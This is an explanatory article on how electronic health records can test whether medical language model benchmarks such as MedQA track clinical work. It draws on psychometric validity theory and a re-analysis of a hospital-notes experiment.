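# Using electronic health records to check what medical language model benchmarks measure

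## What is claimed for medical language models, and what can a health record add?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly by having it predict the next fragment of text, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. Doctors use both general models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, and products made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from the research literature.

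Anyone buying, regulating or relying on a medical language model needs to know how good it is at medicine. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items scored the same way for every model, and many medical benchmarks come from licensing exams. An electronic health record (EHR), a patient's digital file, contains what clinicians saw, decided and did, and often what happened afterwards. Researchers can use these records to check how well scores on exam questions reflect a model's ability to do clinical work.

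### MedQA and its ceiling

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at how the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested the models. They found no agreed standard, but the papers used MedQA most often. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to get a licence.

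A MedQA item has a vignette (a paragraph about a patient), a question, and a short list of answer options, one of which counts as correct. In an invented example, the vignette describes a 61-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure who has felt pressure behind her breastbone for two hours. Her electrocardiogram (ECG) does not show ST elevation, a pattern that usually means a heart artery is completely blocked. Her blood contains too much troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the options are a heart attack without ST elevation, unstable angina, a clot in the lungs, and acid reflux. The correct answer is the heart attack, and a model's score is the percentage of items it answers correctly.

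Those percentages have risen quickly. In July 2023 OpenEvidence (2023) announced that its system was the first to pass 90% on the USMLE, and gave scores of 59% for ChatGPT and 86% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. By September 2026 Darwin, another OpenEvidence model, had achieved the first 100% on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

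If all four models were tested on the same 660 questions, the three runners-up made two, five and six mistakes. A difference of two mistakes is too small to show whether Darwin or Claude Fable 5 is better. When two equally good models differ on only two questions, there is a 50% chance that the same model got both wrong. The perfect score may also cover only part of the benchmark, since Alaa and colleagues used a MedQA set of 1,273 questions.

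Memorization may explain some of this, but is unlikely to explain all of it. MedQA is public, and Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite a finding that 99.21% of its test questions were detectable in one large open collection of training text. But the same researchers also tested models on 7,485 restricted-access questions from the German licensing exams of 2019 to 2024, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 99.31% on the first exam and 98.37% on the second. Students averaged 71% and 75% on the questions without images.

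Darwin scores only 72.8% on MedXpertQA, one of the harder exams, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Harder exams spread the models' scores out again, which helps in ranking the models, but they don't show how the ranking relates to patients.

### From a score to a claim

Alaa and colleagues report that the claims researchers base on such scores range from "encoding clinical knowledge" to "reasoning like a physician". Companies go further. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, talks of "medical superintelligence", though he means a planned system of specialist AI agents and was not interpreting the MedQA result.

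Claims based on exam scores usually leave their reasoning unstated. Licensing bodies treat a pass as evidence that a person has the knowledge to start practising. Models now score higher than the people who pass, so they seem to have at least that knowledge and to be able to apply it.

This only works if the exam measures the same thing in a model as in a person, and there is little reason to assume it does. A medical student who can answer the question about the woman with chest pain has probably also stood at bedsides, taken histories and been wrong in front of a supervisor. The exam doesn't need to cover that experience because people with the knowledge usually have it too. Alaa and colleagues compare the exam to the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do at college, and see no compelling reason to assume that the medical exam is the same proxy for a language model. *Holistic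 Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, likens judging a model by such an exam to judging a driver by the written test on traffic rules.

Cirkel and colleagues knew how students had done on every question in the German exams. Difficulty for students correlated only weakly with difficulty for models, at about 0.32 on the first exam and 0.33 on the second. The second exam had 197 questions without images that at most 30% of students got right, and 323 that at least two leading models got wrong. Only 40 questions were on both lists. Students averaged 63% on the 323 questions, not far below their usual 75%. Some mismatch is inevitable when the best models miss so few questions, because a handful of odd items then makes up much of the list. Still, one would expect a closer match if a model were simply a very strong student.

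Cirkel and colleagues also asked five language models to describe what the questions that were hard only for models had in common. For the second exam, the descriptions mostly converged on choosing the appropriate next action in a realistic situation. This is only weak evidence, since it rests on language models' readings of a sample of questions. Still, it is concerning because choosing the next action is a large part of a doctor's work.

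Exam scores are still useful, because a low score on MedQA is good evidence against using a model on a ward, even if a high score is only weak evidence for using it. Not every developer overclaims, either. OpenEvidence published its perfect score with the caveat that benchmarks test a model alone, while doctors use such tools to aid their own judgment. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 benchmarks and reports that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams, but that how this carries over to practice "remains poorly characterized".

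### What is in the file

An EHR is a collection of entries by different people, none of whom wrote them to test language models.

| Part of the record | Who produces it | What it is chiefly for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage and nursing entries | Nurses | Deciding who needs a doctor first; tracking the patient's condition |
| Admission and progress notes | Doctors, usually daily in hospital | Setting out findings and reasoning for colleagues; supporting the bill and the legal record |
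| Orders and prescriptions | Doctors and other prescribers | Setting tests, drugs and procedures in motion |
| Laboratory results and imaging reports | Laboratory staff and their machines; radiologists | Answering the question behind an order |
| Discharge summary | A ward doctor, at the end of the stay | Informing whoever treats the patient next |
| Diagnosis codes | Often professional coders working from the notes; sometimes doctors | Payment and statistics |
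| Outcomes | No single author; researchers piece them together from later entries | Varies: a return visit, a new result, a date of death |

Suppose the woman in the exam question is a real patient, Mrs Novak. She walks into an emergency department at 21:40. The triage nurse types "chest pain" and records her pulse and blood pressure. The emergency doctor learns that the chest pressure began after dinner and that she has had acid reflux for years. The doctor lists a heart attack, a clot in the lungs and reflux as possible causes, and orders an ECG, a troponin test, a chest X-ray and aspirin. The ECG shows no ST elevation. The first troponin, at 22:05, is 19 nanograms per litre, slightly above the laboratory's limit of 14. The second, at 01:10, is 240. The doctor then enters a heart attack as the working diagnosis, orders a blood thinner and admits her to cardiology.

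In the morning a ward doctor writes a progress note. Such notes typically have four parts, known as SOAP for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. Under Subjective, the doctor writes that Mrs Novak's pain has gone and that she slept badly. Under Objective, the doctor records her vital signs, examination findings and troponin values. The Assessment is a heart attack without ST elevation. The Plan is to image her heart's arteries that afternoon, continue the aspirin and start a statin. The cardiologist later finds a narrowed artery and props it open with a stent.

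She goes home on the third day with a discharge summary that gives the diagnosis in its first line. A week later a coder reads the notes and enters I21.4, the code for this type of heart attack, as the principal diagnosis. R07.9, the code for unspecified chest pain, stays in the file as the reason for admission. Eighteen days after discharge she comes back short of breath, and the hospital adds the visit to her file. If she had gone to a hospital across town instead, the first hospital might have no record of that visit.

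The exam question and the file concern the same illness, but the exam writer has already selected the relevant findings. The vignette includes the raised troponin from the start and mentions reflux only as a wrong option. In the file, the decisive result appears three and a half hours after the patient arrives, and there is no list of four diagnoses to choose from. By discharge, however, the diagnosis appears throughout the record. Anyone testing a model on Mrs Novak's case therefore has to decide the point at which to cut off the file and which entry to treat as the correct diagnosis.

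### How often researchers use records

Most evaluations of medical language models do not use real patient data. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in JAMA, found that only 5% of studies used real patient care data, while Alaa and colleagues found that 40% used hospital data. These figures can seem contradictory.

The JAMA review and Alaa and colleagues sampled different studies. The JAMA review covered 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 and gave each the same weight. ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period, and many researchers ran quick experiments giving it exam questions. Of the studies reviewed, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions. Alaa and colleagues searched five years of open-access papers in PubMed, found 361, and kept the 100 most cited. Their search period began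 well before ChatGPT's release, when work on language models in medicine more often involved processing hospital notes. Selecting by citations probably also favours bigger projects, which are more likely to have access to hospital files.

The categories also differ. Alaa and colleagues sorted papers by whether the test data came from a hospital or was created by researchers. Their hospital category included patient charts of any kind, as well as public research collections such as MIMIC, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. So the 5% describes the typical study of that period, while the 40% describes the most-cited studies.

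Newer counts fall in between. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published up to September 2025. They classified 1,048 (23%) as using real patient data, 1,857 as using simulated scenarios and 1,704 as using exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. The 23% figure may reflect a real rise since the JAMA review, but the two teams used different methods, so the comparison is loose. Among reviews of single specialties, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reports that 24.1% of 187 studies used real patient data, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports 32% of 31. Another 25.7% of the ophthalmology studies described their data too poorly for the reviewers to tell, which is a reason to treat all these percentages with caution.

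Studies that use "real patient data" also test many different things. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included only peer-reviewed studies that ran text-generating models on original EHR data and reported numerical results. It found 196 from January 2023 to November 2024. About a quarter were in radiology, and the largest group, 28 studies, had models do radiology documentation tasks such as drafting reports. These tasks are useful, but they differ considerably from assessing a patient from her file.

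### Two uses of a record

Researchers who do get hold of records can put them to two quite different uses.

One use of health records is to build a new benchmark. Stanford HAI describes this approach in MedHELM, a collection of 31 datasets, 11 of them new, which includes patient notes and coded record data. Each dataset needs a context for the model to read, a prompt, a reference response and a metric. In one example, the context is a note about a 70-year-old man, the prompt is a request for his score on a standard scale of bleeding risk, the reference response is 4, and the metric is exact match. GPT-4o's answer matched, while a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave 3. For Mrs Novak, the context might be everything in her file up to midnight and the reference response "heart attack without ST elevation". This produces new model scores on material closer to ward practice. Such a benchmark's design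 choices still need examining, as Alaa and colleagues point out about MedHELM.

The other use of health records is to test an existing benchmark against outside evidence. A researcher takes several models with known MedQA scores, gives them real cases that call for the same knowledge, and checks whether the models that score higher on the exam also do better on the cases. Alaa and colleagues argue that medicine is unusually well placed to do this because hospitals have so much data on what actually happened. They made a first attempt with notes from a large academic medical center.

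Whether a set of scores is encouraging can depend on whether hospital cases are used as a new benchmark or as a check on an exam. If three models score 95, 90 and 85% on the exam, and 65, 60 and 55% on the cases, the new benchmark shows them doing much worse than their exam scores suggest. The same results are encouraging as a check on the exam, because it ranked the models in the right order. If the models instead scored 84, 86 and 90% on the cases, their average would drop by less than four points, but the exam would have ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

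From here on, the main concern is the outside check, because the disputed claims start from benchmark scores. That check still depends heavily on the other use, because nobody can compare exam results with case results until someone has turned records into cases and scored models on them. Most of the people who have done this wanted to create a new benchmark.

When every leading model scores between 99 and 100% on MedQA, the differences between their scores are too small to predict which will do better on real patients or anywhere else. A study that uses health records to check how well MedQA ranks models therefore has to include older or weaker ones. Studying only today's best models would require a harder benchmark.

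## What would show that a benchmark tracks clinical work?

Suppose a developer claims that a benchmark measures diagnostic reasoning, the ability to work out which illness explains a patient's symptoms and test results. Like intelligence or anxiety, this ability is a construct, meaning that people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what someone does. Psychologists have spent decades developing ways to show that a test measures a construct, and researchers who study language model benchmarks now borrow their methods.

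### Criterion and content validity

The most direct method is to compare the test with something outside it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure. An investigator tests a group of people, obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest, called the criterion, and calculates how closely the two correlate. A test that predicts the criterion has criterion validity, even if it doesn't resemble the criterion. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still find a block test useful if it predicts how well they do the job.

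For diagnostic reasoning, Alaa and colleagues suggest accuracy on real patients as the criterion. The records given to the models would have to end before anyone wrote down the diagnosis, and the correct answer would be the diagnosis doctors later established. If models with higher benchmark scores diagnose more patients correctly, that is evidence that the benchmark measures diagnostic reasoning, while finding no relation between scores and accuracy is evidence against it.

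The criterion can be wrong too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid largely because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating more than the test. A diagnosis code, which serves mainly for billing, has similar weaknesses. For Mrs Novak, the invented patient with chest pain, the steep rise in troponin and the narrowed artery are better evidence of a heart attack than the code I21.4.

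To establish content validity, the makers of a test define the full range of tasks they care about and sample test items from it systematically. For diagnosis, health records can show which complaints bring people to a hospital, how often each illness turns out to be the cause, and how much doctors know when they have to decide. If a quarter of a hospital's emergency patients are over 80 with several illnesses at once, and the benchmark has almost no such patients, that counts against the claim that it tracks clinical work.

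Matching how often each illness occurs among patients isn't enough. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that test makers should choose tasks by importance, including tasks that separate experts from everyone else. A rare but deadly illness may therefore deserve a larger share of the items than its share of patients. A benchmark could also cover every illness in the right proportion and still leave out most of the clinical work, if its vignettes contain only the relevant findings.

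### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity for cases where nobody accepts a single criterion or set of tasks as a complete definition of the ability being tested. On their account, a construct such as an ability gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Investigators use the network to predict how people with more of the ability will behave, then check whether they do.

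Records let researchers make specific predictions about diagnostic reasoning. Mrs Novak's troponin rose from 19 to 240 in three hours, so a model that reasons well should assign a higher probability to a heart attack after the second result than before it. If a researcher changes the 240 to 18, the probability should fall. If models with high benchmark scores make these adjustments more reliably than models with low scores, that supports the claim that the benchmark measures diagnostic reasoning. If the high scorers answer "heart attack" whatever the second result is, they may just be giving the usual exam answer for an older woman with diabetes and chest pain.

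A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Suppose benchmark scores are unrelated to accuracy on hospital records. The benchmark may be poor, diagnosis in that hospital may depend more on ordering the right scan than on reasoning from the notes, or the researchers may have cut off the records too early. One negative study usually can't separate these explanations, which is why Cronbach and Meehl put more weight on many predictions of different kinds.

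There is some dispute about whether this approach suits language models. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He prefers networks partly because anyone can run a model on one more benchmark, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

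Freiesleben would start from the networks that psychologists have worked out for people, but accepts that a model's abilities may relate to each other differently. This is a real risk in medicine, because the questions that are hard for students only weakly match those that are hard for models.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A high correlation with the right criterion can still mislead. Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test's scores depend on both the trait it measures and the method it uses. They therefore ask for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other traits.

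Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and most of their correlations with subtests of general mental alertness were higher. The test therefore gave little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

To apply this approach, a researcher must measure at least two traits, such as diagnosis and drug dosing, by at least two methods, such as exam questions and hospital records. The table gives invented results for two benchmarks that their developers say measure diagnostic reasoning.

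| Correlation of the benchmark's diagnosis scores with | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis from hospital records | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drug dosing in exam questions | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Drug dosing from hospital records | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The two benchmarks predict diagnosis from records equally well. But scores on Benchmark B correlate almost as strongly with dosing as with diagnosis, and most strongly with other exam questions, so it probably measures general ability plus some skill at exam questions. A hospital could still use it to choose the better model, but the benchmark's developer couldn't claim that it measures diagnostic reasoning in particular.

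Many general benchmarks look more like Benchmark B. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as with one another. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The researchers did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise all these correlations.

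Desai and colleagues' result on formats matters for checks against records. Exams usually have multiple-choice questions, while patient cases have free-text answers that another language model may grade. If models rank differently on the exam and the cases, the change of format may be part of the reason. If the same model grades both a benchmark and the cases, the two rankings may agree more closely than they should.

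### What a score is supposed to mean

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. Messick built a unified theory on this idea. He argued that criterion, content and discriminant evidence all bear on whether a particular interpretation or use of the scores is justified, and are not separate kinds of validity that a developer can pick from. We therefore can't say whether MedQA is valid until we know what someone wants to conclude from it. Its scores might support the claim that a model knows the standard treatments, but not the claim that it can diagnose patients from their files.

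Messick names two main ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. First, the test may leave out important parts of the construct. For example, an exam may never require the model to decide what to ask or which medical test to order. Second, something irrelevant to the construct may affect the scores. A model may score too high because the answer options contain clues or because it saw the questions in training. To check for this, researchers can remove the options or write new questions from recent records.

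Irrelevant difficulty can also make scores too low, and people may disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, a model might miss Mrs Novak's heart attack because it misreads a nurse's abbreviation. A developer who defines diagnostic reasoning as reasoning from clearly stated facts can call the abbreviation irrelevant, but one who defines it as diagnosis as doctors practise it has to count the error as a failure of reasoning. It is best to choose the definition before seeing the results, because afterwards it's tempting to choose the one that makes the benchmark look valid.

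Messick also counts the consequences of using a test as part of validity, which Borsboom and others think makes the concept too broad to define clearly. But Messick counts a bad consequence against validity only when it comes from a flaw in the test. Suppose a hospital chooses a model by its benchmark score, and the model then does badly with patients who speak little English. If the benchmark included no such patients, this result counts against using the score to choose a model.

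Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this view into a procedure for benchmarks: state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) notes that even a well-designed benchmark cannot settle some conditions, such as whether a proxy resembles the real outcome.

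Many articles that introduce benchmarks give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of this kind, known as construct validity, even though the reviewers counted arguments as evidence, such as the claim that a design better captured what users wanted. Fewer than a third (31.2%) compared their results with a more realistic setting. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. The review didn't cover medical journals, so it is only a rough guide to medical benchmarks.

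### Level, ranking and item

When researchers compare a benchmark with patient cases, they can ask three different things, and the answers need not agree.

Researchers can test whether models are less accurate on real cases than on the benchmark. If a model's accuracy is m on the benchmark and c on the real cases, the drop is m − c. The drop matters to anyone who wants to read a benchmark score of 90% as "right nine times out of ten" on real cases.

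They can ask about ranking: do the models that do better on the benchmark also do better on the cases? This matters to anyone choosing between models. The usual measure is Spearman's ρ (rho), which compares the order of the models on the two tests. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models come 1st to 5th on the benchmark and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on the cases. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and exactly reversed orders give −1.

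Finally, researchers can check, question by question, whether a model is more likely to be right about a real patient when it has correctly answered a benchmark question that calls for the same knowledge. This matters to anyone who wants to use a benchmark to find out which topics a model can handle.

ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, ranked models reliably even though its scores overstated how often they would be right on new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers collected a new set of images by the original method and retested well-known models. The models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same.

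A Chinese-language medical benchmark had less encouraging results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. The models' rankings also varied between parts of the benchmark. The drop in scores is too large to be due to chance. The changes in ranking are weaker evidence, because the guideline scores are close together, like the top MedQA scores.

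### Why α needs β

The item question calls for two conditional probabilities. Alaa and colleagues defined α as the probability that a model is right about a real case, given that it answered the matching benchmark question correctly:

α = P(correct on case | correct on item)

They reported α for several models as a measure of how well MedQA predicts performance on hospital notes, and wrote that it should approach 1 if the benchmark had perfect criterion validity. But α alone can't show whether a model's MedQA answers help predict which cases it will get right. A model that gets 95% of cases right, whether or not it answered the matching question correctly, has an α of 0.95 even though its MedQA answers are no help in predicting its errors.

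The missing figure is the probability that the model is right about a case when it got the matching question wrong:

β = P(correct on case | wrong on item)

A correct answer is a good sign that the model will do well on similar patients if α is well above β, and no sign at all if the two are equal. A benchmark with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1 is much more informative about a model's strengths and weaknesses than one where both are 0.95, although the model in the second case is far safer to use.

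It might seem enough to compare α with the model's overall accuracy on the cases, and Alaa and colleagues did so. The trouble is that overall accuracy already contains α. If every question has the same number of matching cases, a share m of the cases belongs to questions that the model got right, and the rest to questions that it got wrong. So

overall accuracy = mα + (1 − m)β

Subtracting this from α gives

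α − overall accuracy = (1 − m)(α − β)

Comparing α with overall accuracy on the cases understates the difference between α and β, and it does so more as benchmark accuracy rises. For example, a model with a benchmark accuracy of 0.8, an α of 0.55 and a β of 0.30 has an overall accuracy on the cases of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50. Its α is only five points higher than that, even though the model is nearly twice as likely to be right about a patient when it got the matching question right as when it got it wrong. With a benchmark accuracy of 0.95, the same 25-point difference between α and β would put α just 1.25 points above overall accuracy.

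Anyone who knows m, α and the overall accuracy can work out β by rearranging the formula:

β = (overall accuracy − mα) / (1 − m)

The estimate of β is unreliable when m is close to 1, because small rounding errors in the other figures become large errors in β. Even with the full data, β then depends on very few questions. A model that scores 99% on a MedQA set of 1,273 questions gets about 13 wrong. Ten matching cases for each would give 130 cases but cover only 13 pieces of knowledge. β is undefined for a model with a perfect score.

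A difference between α and β also has more than one possible cause. Some topics are easy for every model, both on exams and in hospitals, and that alone makes α larger than β. To find out whether the answer is evidence about a particular model, researchers need to compare models that got the same question right with models that got it wrong.

Item response theory estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, and uses them to predict individual answers. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies it to medical benchmarks, estimating the questions' properties from 57 models' answers and then predicting how other models will answer held-out questions. This tests predictions only within the benchmarks. If the questions were matched to patient cases, researchers could use the same approach to test whether a model's answer to a question helps predict its performance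 on the matching case, after accounting for the topic's difficulty and the model's ability.

A benchmark can rank two models correctly even if α equals β for both. This would happen if one model had a benchmark accuracy of 0.9 and got 70% of cases right, and another had an accuracy of 0.8 and got 60% right, whether or not their benchmark answers were correct. The ranking can also be wrong when α exceeds β for both models. If the first model had an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2, it would get 47% of cases right. A second model with a benchmark accuracy of 0.7, an α of 0.7 and a β of 0.4 would get 61% right, but the benchmark would rank it lower.

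### How correlations mislead

Most evidence about rankings is correlational. Messick notes that researchers sometimes have to do without criterion studies because samples are small, criteria are unreliable or scores cover a narrow range. Studies of medical benchmarks can have all three problems.

Unreliable scores make a correlation too low. Reliability is the share of the differences between models' scores that reflects real differences and not chance, such as which cases happened to be in the set. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent,

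observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark × reliability of case scores)

If the true correlation between benchmark scores and scores on patient cases is 0.9, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.62. Most of the shortfall comes from noisy measurement, but a reader might conclude that the benchmark is a mediocre guide. Scores on patient cases are often noisier than benchmark scores, because there may be few cases and some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. Researchers can correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but they need good estimates of both. If both tests share an error, such as a grader that favours long answers, the observed correlation may be too high.

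The choice of models matters just as much. Suppose a set of models has benchmark scores with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 12 points, and the correlation with case scores is 0.8. If a researcher keeps only models of similar quality, so that the standard deviation falls to 3 points, the correlation drops to about 0.32. This calculation assumes that the benchmark predicts case scores as accurately as before, so the correlation drops only because the models differ less.

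Adding some very weak models to a group of strong ones can raise the correlation between benchmark scores and performance on clinical work from 0.32 to 0.8, without making the benchmark any better at telling the strong ones apart. A hospital choosing between three leading models needs to know the correlation among leading models, which is also the hardest to measure.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how to test whether a benchmark predicts performance on other tasks. They compared scores on common-sense benchmarks with performance on eight other tasks that require common sense. They used 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Since bigger models tend to be better at everything, the researchers controlled for size, family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks. They also checked whether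 the common-sense scores improved predictions for a model family they had left out. The benchmarks clearly and consistently helped predict performance on only two of the eight tasks. Cleaned-up versions predicted no better than the originals.

The same controls would suit a study of MedQA and hospital cases. But if general ability is part of what makes a model good at diagnosis, controlling for it also removes some of what the benchmark ought to measure, so the study should report the correlation with and without the controls.

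Chance also affects the observed correlation. With 31 models and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79, so the data fit both a weak relationship and a strong one. The standard calculation converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.693. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.189. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.323 and 1.064, which convert back to 0.31 and 0.79. With only seven models, the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.93. Intervals for Spearman's ρ are slightly wider. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

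Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Developers often make several versions of one model, and many medical models are adapted from the same few general ones. Desai and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated their intervals. If 31 models provide only as much information as ten unrelated ones, a correlation of 0.6 has an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Adding patients makes each model's case score more reliable, but narrowing that interval much requires more models, preferably unrelated ones.

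## What happened when MedQA was checked against hospital notes?

Researchers were checking licensing exams against later performance long before language models took them. Alaa and colleagues cite a 1996 study of whether medical students' answers to exam questions predicted their later scores on similar questions, and a 2014 study that compared doctors' USMLE scores with their long-term professional success. Alaa and colleagues wanted to run the same kind of check on language models, using hospital notes as the later test.

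Alaa and colleagues posted a preprint of their paper in March 2025 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They spend most of the paper arguing that researchers should validate medical benchmarks. The experiment takes up only a few pages, and they call it a proof of concept.

### From exam question to patient note

Alaa and colleagues started with MedQA questions from Step 1 and Step 2 of the USMLE, which cover basic science and clinical knowledge. They split each item into the vignette and the question itself, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

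Next they classified the correct answer as a drug or a diagnosis. They gave each drug its code in RxNorm, a standard American list of drug names, and each diagnosis its code in SNOMED, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. Codes help because doctors write the same thing in many ways. For example, "NSTEMI" and "non-ST elevation MI" both mean the type of heart attack that Mrs Novak had.

The researchers then searched the records of a large academic medical center for progress notes that mentioned the drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", the last two parts of a SOAP note. They kept about ten notes for each question. According to the paper's appendix, they removed the Plan from each note, replaced the vignette with the rest, and asked the original question with the original answer options.

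In Mrs Novak's case, the search would start from the exam question about the woman with chest pain, whose answer is a heart attack without ST elevation. It would find the note from Mrs Novak's first morning on the ward, because its Assessment gives that diagnosis. The model would read her note and choose among the heart attack, unstable angina, a clot in the lungs and acid reflux. It would then do the same for about nine other patients.

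### The results

The table gives the preprint's results. α is a model's accuracy on notes whose matching exam question it got right, and β is its accuracy on notes whose matching question it got wrong. Alaa and colleagues did not report β, and the values here are recalculated from their figures.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on notes | α | β (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
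| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are general models from OpenAI and Meta. The other five came from the top of a public leaderboard for medical language models. The paper also lists GPT-3.5 and OpenBioLLM among the models tested, but this table has no results for them.

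Every model did worse on the notes. Average accuracy fell from 61% to 36%, with drops ranging from 6 points for Llama 3 to 43 for GPT-4.

Alaa and colleagues drew two further conclusions that do not fit the table very well. They saw "a modest correlation" between the models' scores on MedQA and on the notes. They also concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients, because α was barely higher than overall accuracy on the notes.

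### The ranking

Spearman's ρ between the seven models' scores on MedQA and on the notes is about −0.03, which is essentially no correlation, so "modest" overstates it. PMY MedLlama came first on MedQA and tied for fourth on the notes, while Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the notes. The paper's text says that GPT-4 leads on MedQA, but the table has it second, four points behind PMY MedLlama. This error doesn't affect the researchers' point, since neither model leads on the notes.

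GPT-4 often gave no answer when shown a note. Alaa and colleagues say that this makes the results harder to interpret, but they don't say how often it happened or how they scored it. If they counted missing answers as wrong and GPT-4 skipped 42% of the notes, its accuracy on the notes it did answer would match Llama 3's 48%. Leaving GPT-4 out raises ρ to 0.13.

Leaving out other models changes the correlation more. ρ is 0.21 without Llama 3 and −0.64 without Orpomed, which came last on both tests. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.03 among seven models runs from about −0.77 to 0.74, so the table doesn't establish whether MedQA ranks models well or badly.

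The models are also less varied than you might expect from their number. A copy of the leaderboard hosted by TachyHealth lists JSL MedLlama and a model called orpo_med_v3, probably a version of Orpomed, as fine-tuned Llama models with about 8 billion parameters each. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of texts. Their average scores on the leaderboard's medical tests were almost identical, at 73.85 and 73.94. In the experiment, however, Orpomed scored 12 points lower than JSL MedLlama on MedQA, possibly because of a different version of the model or a different way of prompting it. Either would be a concern because ρ depends so much on Orpomed.

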